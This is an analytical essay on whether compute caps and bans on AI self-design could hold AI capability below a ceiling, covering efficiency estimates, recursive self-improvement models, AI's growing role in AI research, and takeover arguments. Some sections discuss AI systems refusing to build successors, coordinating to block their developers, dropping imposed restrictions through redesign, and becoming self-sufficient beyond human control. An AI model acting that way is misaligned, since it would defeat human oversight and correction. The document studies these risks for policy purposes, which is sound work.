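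In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made a second estimate by combining results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as C = k ln(F) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k as 0.168 by comparing large and small models within three of Meta's model families, because each family used the same recipe throughout. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor varies widely when estimated from each family alone (4, 5 and 20), and the full range is 1 to 50.

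Their figures also suggest that capability would keep rising under a cap on training computation, but more slowly. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (0.56 units). With training computation held fixed, better methods alone would still have added about 0.3 units a year, although that estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, a gain the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about two years instead of one.

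MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation any model had used to reach each level of capability, and fits a line to how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

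| Yearly gain in efficiency | Who gives it | What it measures | How long a 100-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training before post-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on a combined scale | 2.6 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | Catching up with existing capability | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with existing capability | 1.1 years |

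In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on some of these estimates gives a personal best guess of about 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate the cap would last two years, with a range of 1.2 to 6.6 years across the interval.

The MIRI figures are the least reliable. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results for different capability levels ranged from about 1.2× to more than 19,000× a year, and suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training were responsible. When the author removed both models, the estimate fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter dropped the objection about the two models and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but still doubted the method.

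Which rate applies depends on whether anyone has already built a model at the dangerous level. Catching up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's capability with 3 percent of its training computation. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot produce the first model at the dangerous level. If no such model exists yet, the lower rates are probably closer. If one does, the higher rates are a better guide to how soon others can match it while staying under the cap. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is at four times the MIRI limit. A legal run could match it after 15 months if the rate is 3 times a year, 6 months if it is 16 and 4 months if it is 60.

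The factor of 100 is also a guess because, as Scher and colleagues say, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. Raising the margin from 100 to 1,000 makes the cap last only 50% longer. For a fixed cap to last ten years, the margin would need to be about 59,000 if efficiency triples each year, or about 60 million if it grows sixfold each year.

Progress won't follow the formula smoothly either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and a regulator could have had very little warning of it.

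### Lowering the cap

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve, and MIRI's draft provides for this. A technical body would test new models and update the thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes that last up to thirty days before the United States and China have to approve them.

If efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall to a third each year to hold capability steady. After five years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be down to 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level where the original draft starts to require any monitoring. The limit on private clusters also has to shrink for inspectors to stay as sure that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to one in about two and a half years. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers in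 another year or two. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

The authorities also have to know how fast to lower the cap. If they cut it to a third each year while efficiency grows sixfold, the margin halves each year, and a margin of 100 lasts 6.6 years. If efficiency actually grows sixteenfold each year, the margin lasts 2.8 years. This is still much better than a fixed cap, and it gives someone time to notice that the schedule is too slow. A body that tests models regularly could correct its estimate of the rate, although some of the tests would have the same problems with harnesses and reasoning settings seen in Astra's scores.

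Lowering the cap on training doesn't remove a model that a developer has already trained legally and that turns out to be dangerous. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy, and that a government that deleted all its copies couldn't prove this to a rival. Inspectors would then have to control who runs the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. So the cap has to come down before anyone reaches the dangerous level, while the case for lowering it still rests on a forecast.

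Keeping clusters small also offers less protection if developers can link many of them to train one model. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training would produce. He expects a competent adversary might be able to disguise that traffic.

### Slowing the research

Another reply is that a cap would slow the progress that erodes it. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so with fewer chips they should find fewer that work. If the cap halved the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, and the margin of 100 would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

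Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 improvements in methods used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating how much computation researchers used to develop each one. Limiting researchers to eight H100 GPUs, or to the total number of operations used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements in either case. A quarter needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. He concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances don't depend on large amounts of computation and can improve even small models.

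The effect may be larger than this suggests. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or much of the work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. The compute used in such experiments is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and look for methods that suit small runs.

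Half of the improvements may also be worth much more or much less than half of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the gains to very few changes. Measured logarithmically, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain at the scale of 2023 models. The gain also depends on model size. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

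Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would even require monitoring. So a cap wouldn't have prevented the discovery of the transformer, the most valuable on his list, but it would have limited the benefits, because people couldn't have trained the very large models in which it helps most. At a fixed scale of 10²³ FLOP, the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of only about 2.2 times a year, so a margin of 100 would last 5.7 years. That figure leaves out post-training and rests on a very long extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. I still expect progress under a cap to be slower than the historical rates, because those come from years when developers were also building ever larger models.

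Scher and colleagues would restrict the research directly instead of relying on the cap. Their proposed agreement would control or ban work on more efficient chips, on training across scattered clusters, and on methods that sharply reduce the computation a general model needs. It would not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would check that permitted runs use only approved methods, and would interview researchers, of whom perhaps thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions like these to hold AI back for more than a few months.

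Part of the progress would be hard to catch in this way. The researcher in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of the efficiency gain probably comes from better training data. Paying experts to write clearer worked examples is ordinary commercial work and may not look like research into algorithms. MIRI's draft does require developers to hand over their data for runs above 10²² FLOP, so inspectors would see some of that data. Interviews and lists of researchers would also catch less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

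## What happens when the system takes part in its own design

Most writing on AI self-improvement still starts from an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same again. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. For anyone setting a limit on capability, the worry starts at a lower level, when a system can design AI about as well as its makers can.

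Good's argument concerns a system's ability to improve itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system would also have a motive. A more capable system can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever the goal is, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself. On this view, a system could try to improve itself without being asked, and a developer who wants to prevent this has to work against the system's other goals.

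But the ability to design something better doesn't guarantee an explosion. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code and makes it run faster. If someone runs the compiler on its own source code, it might become 20 percent faster. A second pass might add another 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gains stop. He reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that also gets better at improving itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarises, showed that a chain of slightly better AIs leads to superintelligence if each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. That assumption fails for the compiler, and whether it holds for AI research is an empirical question.

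### What a ban on self-design would have to cover

A system can rewrite itself, write a successor, or help people who are writing one. Rutt's agreement dealt mainly with self-modification, and an experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of what banning only self-modification would stop. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six American universities gave a freely downloadable model access to its own 27 billion weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a workspace for running code. They switched off training tools. The model could run itself up to twenty times to test a change before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three changes. The best raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, another added 4 points, and the third made no significant difference.

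These gains were small and didn't accumulate, because every session started from the original weights. Three smaller versions of the model either changed nothing or damaged themselves, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. The experiment used one graphics chip for a few hours. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have little chance of noticing that under MIRI's draft agreement, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

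An operator can also get around a ban on self-rewriting by having one model edit another. The Rio Times describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 percent of a separate small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Yampolskiy had already noted that the "self" is hard to define, because repeated rewriting may leave none of the original code. He suggests thinking of the system as creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A law that treated those two cases differently would mostly affect whether developers label the result a modified system or a new one.

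The term "recursive self-improvement" wouldn't settle the scope of a ban either. METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from AI systems into AI development, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Still others reserve it for a process that runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it for an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, which the company says hasn't happened. A ban using Anthropic's definition would therefore not stop any current work, while one using the broadest definition would stop engineers at AI companies from using coding assistants.

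A government could take a middle course and require people to choose the research questions and approve every training run. The leading companies already work roughly this way, so the rule wouldn't slow current work. It would matter later, if AI systems became able to make those decisions and companies wanted to let them.

### How fast the loop would run

A small model of growth shows what is at stake if AI systems do take over the research. Let A be software capability, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

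A = Rʳ

where r measures how well research pays off. If r is 2, doubling the total research quadruples capability. If r is 0.5, people need four times as much research to double it. Now let AI systems do all the research, so that research accumulates in proportion to their capability:

dR/dt = A

Doubling A requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, but the AI systems doing that research are twice as capable. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 2 that factor is about 0.71, so each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, and at r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last.

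Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table gives the time to reach a ceiling three doublings away, and the time to use up the 100-fold margin from the earlier calculation of how long a fixed compute cap lasts.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Ceiling three doublings away | Ceiling 100 times away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 26 months | 37 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 months | 80 months |
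| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 84 months | 99 years |

At r = 2 the doubling time shrinks so quickly that capability becomes infinite after 41 months. No real system will do that, so something the model leaves out must eventually slow the growth, but until then, raising the ceiling adds almost no time. At r = 0.5 capability grows by the same amount every year, and a 100-fold margin lasts about a century. That could well be enough for Aguirre's purpose, which is to wait until people have the science and institutions to go further.

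Even so, the system eventually crosses the ceiling in every row. A low r delays the crossing, and only a hard limit on what software can achieve, or an enforced ban, prevents it. This partly supports Landry, but a crossing after 99 years poses a very different problem for a government than one after 37 months.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists and AI researchers (2026) try to measure r and the other links in the loop. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. This "self-sustaining acceleration" happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research (r in the growth model), the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient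 algorithms. The growth model sets the product of the last two to 1 because it assumes that AI systems do all the work and that their research output rises in proportion to software quality.

They estimate r by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the main inputs to research, so r is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the combined benchmark scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. At r = 1, those 4.5 points must roughly double the speed of research for the loop to sustain itself, a speedup of about 15 percent per point.

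To see whether AI reaches 15 percent per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. With r = 1, 9 percent per point, and no growth in staff or chips, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, a ceiling three doublings away would hold for about four years.

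That result could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The result depends just as much on r. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so even the 9 percent average would exceed it. With a gain of 2.5 times, which Cunningham and colleagues cite for pretraining at the largest scale, r is 0.83 and the threshold rises to 18 percent.

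METR, where two of the nine work, calls the calibration "very loose". The calibration gives reason to doubt that the loop sustained itself over the past two years, but much less reason to be confident that it won't over the next two. METR says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the growth model leaves out

The growth model includes only software. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, chips to run the AI researchers, data and, for now, people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A thousand AI researchers sharing one cluster will spend a lot of time waiting for it. How much this slows them depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and attempts to measure that have been inconclusive.

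AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computation, the run would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster. A spurt that doubles efficiency could still carry a system over a capability ceiling that is less than one doubling away.

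Computing power could act as a hard limit if new algorithms need larger training runs to pay off. Gundlach and colleagues found this for the transformer, which helps large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version. Let T be training computation, and let capability C be

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T. After that, C stays at T² until someone adds computation. If this model were exactly right, MIRI's compute cap would also cap self-improvement, because any new methods an AI discovered beyond that point wouldn't raise C. The real relationship is probably less strict, since some methods help at every scale. But this is the best reason to combine a ban on self-design with a cap on training, because each may block progress that the other allows.

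The growth model also leaves out an effect that would speed up progress. It holds the stock of chips fixed, but a company with better AI earns more and buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can help sustain an acceleration that the software loop couldn't sustain alone. A treaty that limits chip purchases would weaken the economic loop.

Finally, A stands for a single capability, but a ceiling may cover several. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms and only a little better at most other work. Inspectors who tested persuasion, medicine and hacking might see nothing unusual for a while. The gains could spread later, for instance if the narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. A ceiling therefore needs a separate limit on skill at AI research, even though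 that skill does no direct harm.

### What AI systems now do in AI research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code. In a survey, 130 research staff judged their own work and reported four times as much output, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

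Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to research. The company gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method for the agents, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale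 models.

Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. The models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model from the previous November. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, it favoured the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at spotting certain mistakes, which is a more limited skill than choosing a research direction.

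Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises similar figures that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the increase may come from researchers handing over different tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the same day as the figures, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety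 monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

All these numbers come from companies that sell the systems, and a company can gain from appearing further ahead than it is. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR spent eleven weeks on interviews, confidential research and data on unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, and it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It also found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

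Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to go public. Readers therefore have to take the central estimate largely on trust.

If the estimate is about right, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Even a single lasting speed-up of 1.9 times is a problem for a fixed ceiling. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, which triples each year in the slowest estimate for the compute cap, also grew 1.9 times as fast. It would then rise about eightfold a year, and the 100-fold margin would last 2.2 years instead of 4.2. This calculation is only a rough guide, because METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency. It also assumes that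 the speed increases only once. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the speed to keep rising with no growth in staff or chips, and one year at a higher rate isn't enough to establish that.

The best evidence of what AI still can't do is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days to work, $3,000 of model credit and a further budget for graphics chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

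The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small, artificial data sets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half their model credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on in the same direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they got similar results.

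The sample is two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also appeared since. But the failures fit the companies' own reports that people still supply most of the ideas. People disagree about how much ideas matter. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed progress up a great deal without good research taste. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single design change accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency, which suggests that rare ideas matter more than Anthropic's argument implies.

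Systems that modify themselves exist mainly in small experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a branching archive of coding agents that alter their own code. It keeps agents according to their scores on two programming tests. Kirgis and colleagues note that some parts of the search process stay unchanged. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of such work, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them, but found no study that establishes unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

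### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that the motive Omohundro describes gives an AI reason not to improve itself. He thinks a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons that it threatens people. Its goals may differ from its predecessor's, it will have a use for the same resources, and it will be better at getting them. Salib writes of what an AI would fear or want only as shorthand for how a capable, goal-seeking system would act.

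Salib argues that an AI cannot reliably avoid the danger by giving its successor the same goal, because a system trained to pursue one goal often learns a different one that went with it during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The factory owner would get more paper clips, but by the first AI's standard the successor would be a failure that used up the metal, so the first AI would do better not to build it.

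Salib then asks in what order three abilities appear: improving oneself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with one's own goals. In the dangerous orders, out of six possible, the AI either can align its successors before it needs to worry about them or doesn't notice the danger until it can align them. He thinks the easiest ability will most likely come first, so an AI would recognise the danger, then become able to improve itself, and only much later solve alignment. He predicts that capability would plateau near human level without anyone enforcing a limit, at least if AIs have their way.

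Current systems can explain the risks of misaligned AI at length, but they don't refuse to write the code for their successors whenever an engineer asks. Salib could answer that they aren't yet the kind of persistent, goal-seeking agents he has in mind. He may be right, but then his argument offers no protection while such systems do more and more of the work on the next generation. An AI that values following instructions would also have no reason to refuse, as long as it expected its successor to follow them too.

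The refusal would also have to succeed against human opposition. If one model declined to work on its successor, its developer could retrain it, use an older model or go back to human engineers. Salib thinks AIs could resist collectively, because research on algorithms in games suggests that algorithms can cooperate more easily than humans can. That should worry anyone who wants a ceiling in order to keep humans in control. Systems that can coordinate across companies and block their developers' plans are already outside that control, even if they use this ability to prevent an upgrade.

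An AI would also stop improving itself where its own goals were at risk, which could be far from the level people consider safe. Salib grants that faster hardware would be a fairly low-risk improvement for the AI, although he thinks people might notice it building a semiconductor factory. His argument gives some reason to doubt that a goal-seeking AI would race to rewrite itself, but it gives regulators almost nothing to rely on.

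### Improvement as a supervised process

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI technology can improve recursively without any agent trying to improve itself. He describes AI development as a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, preparing data, training a model and testing it. A separate system can do each task as a service, and better services speed up the development of the next ones. Under this arrangement, people can keep choosing the aims and inspecting the products.

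OpenAI's figures largely fit this pattern. According to Infobae, its agents, working alone, complete 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35 percent of those to launch runs and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run its models. When work is divided this way, a person can check the results at handovers and stop the process. There would be far fewer handovers if a single agent planned, trained and released its own successor.

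Drexler's picture addresses Omohundro's argument better than Good's. If no system in the process has a goal that its own improvement would serve, the motive for self-improvement disappears. The feedback remains, because dR/dt = A applies equally to one agent and to ten thousand services. Rutt's ban on self-modification wouldn't apply to the process, since no service changes itself. A ceiling on the services would have to limit how capable the systems they produce may become, regardless of which system modified which.

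Supervision slows the loop as long as people actually do it. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If human decisions take 5 percent of the time in a project and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most 20 times faster. A regulator could use this limit deliberately by making each doubling of capability wait for a year of human evaluation. Development at r = 2 would then take at least as long as at r = 1. A ceiling three doublings away would last at least 36 months instead of 26, and one at 100 times the starting capability would last at least 80 months instead of 37.

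The waiting period would burden the company most when the wait was most useful. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. The reviewer improves quality, but it also means that one AI increasingly checks the work of another. Drexler's process can change in this way step by step until people approve results they no longer understand, without anyone breaking a rule against self-improvement.

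### Whether a restriction survives redesign

A system that helps design its successor might leave out a restriction its developers gave it, such as a rule never to connect to outside networks. Goertzel's AI Nanny would face this problem when it handed over to a more intelligent successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a system could prove that its successor would keep the restriction. The term "tiling" comes from tiled floors, because each agent approves a successor of the same pattern, which approves another.

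An agent that acts only when it can prove that the action won't break the rule must also prove this before it builds a successor. It can't check every decision the successor will make, particularly if the successor is cleverer, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only on a proof that the action is safe, whatever the successor proves is true, and therefore everything it does will be safe.

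The second step fails. If the successor uses the same system of logic as the agent, the agent has to prove that anything provable in its own logic is true. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So an agent that insisted on this standard would refuse to build even an exact copy of itself. It could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but each later successor would need a weaker logic than the one before, and a simple chain of this kind ends after a fixed number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle in some idealised settings, but left the problem open for agents that have to deal with probabilities, as any agent in the real world does.

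A successor can keep a restriction even if nobody has proved that it will, just as people trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. The result concerns certainty, but a restriction meant to last thirty years can have a small chance of failure at each redesign and still be likely to last. If that chance were 1 percent and developers redesigned the system twice a year, the restriction would have about a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty years. At 0.1 percent, it would have about a 94 percent chance. But nobody knows how to establish either figure for a neural network. As Salib notes, the goals such a system has learned are spread across billions of weights, and nobody can reliably identify them.

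Engineers who build self-modifying systems have mostly stopped requiring proof that a change is an improvement. The Gödel machine, an older design that Yampolskiy describes, searches for a new version of its own code that it can prove is better. He concludes that searching all possible programs this way takes far too much computation to be practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores instead. Developers could add a test for the restriction, which would catch violations that show up during testing. Without one, any variant that ignored the restriction and wrote slightly better code as a result would score higher, and its descendants could gradually fill the archive even though nobody had decided to remove the restriction.

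## Whether selection among many systems breaks the ceiling

Unplanned selection could strip a restriction from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Landry expects the same kind of selection to happen on a far larger scale, among all the machines in use and the factories that make them. Substrate-needs convergence requires many differing systems, some of which last longer or multiply faster than others, but none of them has to rewrite itself or have goals of its own. If Landry is right, a ceiling on capability could fail even if it blocked every deliberate attempt to pass it.

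### The steps of the argument

Landry explained the theory on The Jim Rutt Show. Remmelt Ellen, whom he mentored, gives a much fuller written account in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, and Will Petillo reduces the theory to eight premises and a conclusion in *What if alignment is not enough*. Applied to a capability ceiling, the argument has six steps.

1. Machines need upkeep. Chips, cables and cooling systems wear out, so a system that runs for decades needs a supply of new parts.

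2. What machines do in the world affects which machines come next. An engineer who is tired of replacing a corroded part designs one that corrodes less, so the old part's failures shape the new design.

3. Variants that persist and grow become common. Designs that break early, or that nobody copies, disappear.

4. People gradually drop out of the loop. Machines are cheaper for much of the work, and some places suit them better. Landry's example is the chip factory, which already keeps people out of its clean rooms as far as it can because they bring in dust and moisture.

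5. Each small gain stays. People may close one route by which machines influence their own design, but the machines keep the improvements that have already come through it.

6. The conditions machines need are deadly to living things. Ellen points out that manufacturers melt silicon ore at about 1,400°C, and that finished hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures than a human body.

The sixth step is that losing control leads to extinction, but a ceiling could fail even if it didn't. Petillo also includes the premise that no system can control itself well enough to stop the drift, which is a separate claim about engineering.

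The first three steps could also describe the history of the bicycle. Riders and manufacturers kept the designs that worked, and nobody lost control, because bicycles don't build other bicycles. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps.

Landry's argument doesn't require an AI to seek power or, as in Omohundro's, to work out that more capability would help it reach its goal. Rutt objected that a simple network with no inner life would have no urge to preserve itself or grow. Landry agreed, and compared such systems to the first living cells, which didn't intend to reproduce either. When Rutt said that many early cells probably couldn't reproduce, Landry answered that those cells had died out.

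Inspectors who look for a plan to gain power could therefore miss the process. Suppose a company runs two equally capable AI systems, and its payroll and ordering depend so heavily on one that switching it off would stop the business for a week. Neither system has a plan to survive. After ten years of budget cuts, though, the one the company depends on is more likely to still be running, and the company will probably have built its newer software around it.

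### Whether people drop out of the loop

The written versions of the theory assume AI well above any ceiling. Petillo assumes a superintelligence that can shape world events. Ellen writes about "fully autonomous" AI that can keep itself going without people, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. In his conversation with Rutt, Landry discusses the weaker systems that a ceiling would allow and claims that they would become self-sufficient too.

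In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings. It would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, and perhaps protect itself from geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's AI systems clearly can't do this. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, because she expects companies to rush to automate each part of the industry once AI can handle it.

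Cotra also thinks self-sufficiency requires a very broad set of extreme capabilities, including the ability to discover new science, whereas Landry told Rutt that the systems could be a tenth as smart as people. If Cotra is right, a ceiling would help considerably to keep people involved, since machines that can't run a chip industry still need people who can. Landry could reply that bacteria maintain themselves with no intelligence at all, but bacteria build themselves from chemicals in their surroundings, while a computer depends on mines, refineries and factories on several continents.

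More plausibly, people would automate this industry for weak machines, one step at a time. Each mine and factory could run on narrow software or moderately capable AI, with no system above the ceiling. Rutt's proposal to keep machines from automating their own supply chains is meant to prevent this. A capability limit doesn't replace that rule, because the limit applies to each system separately and the danger comes from how the systems work together.

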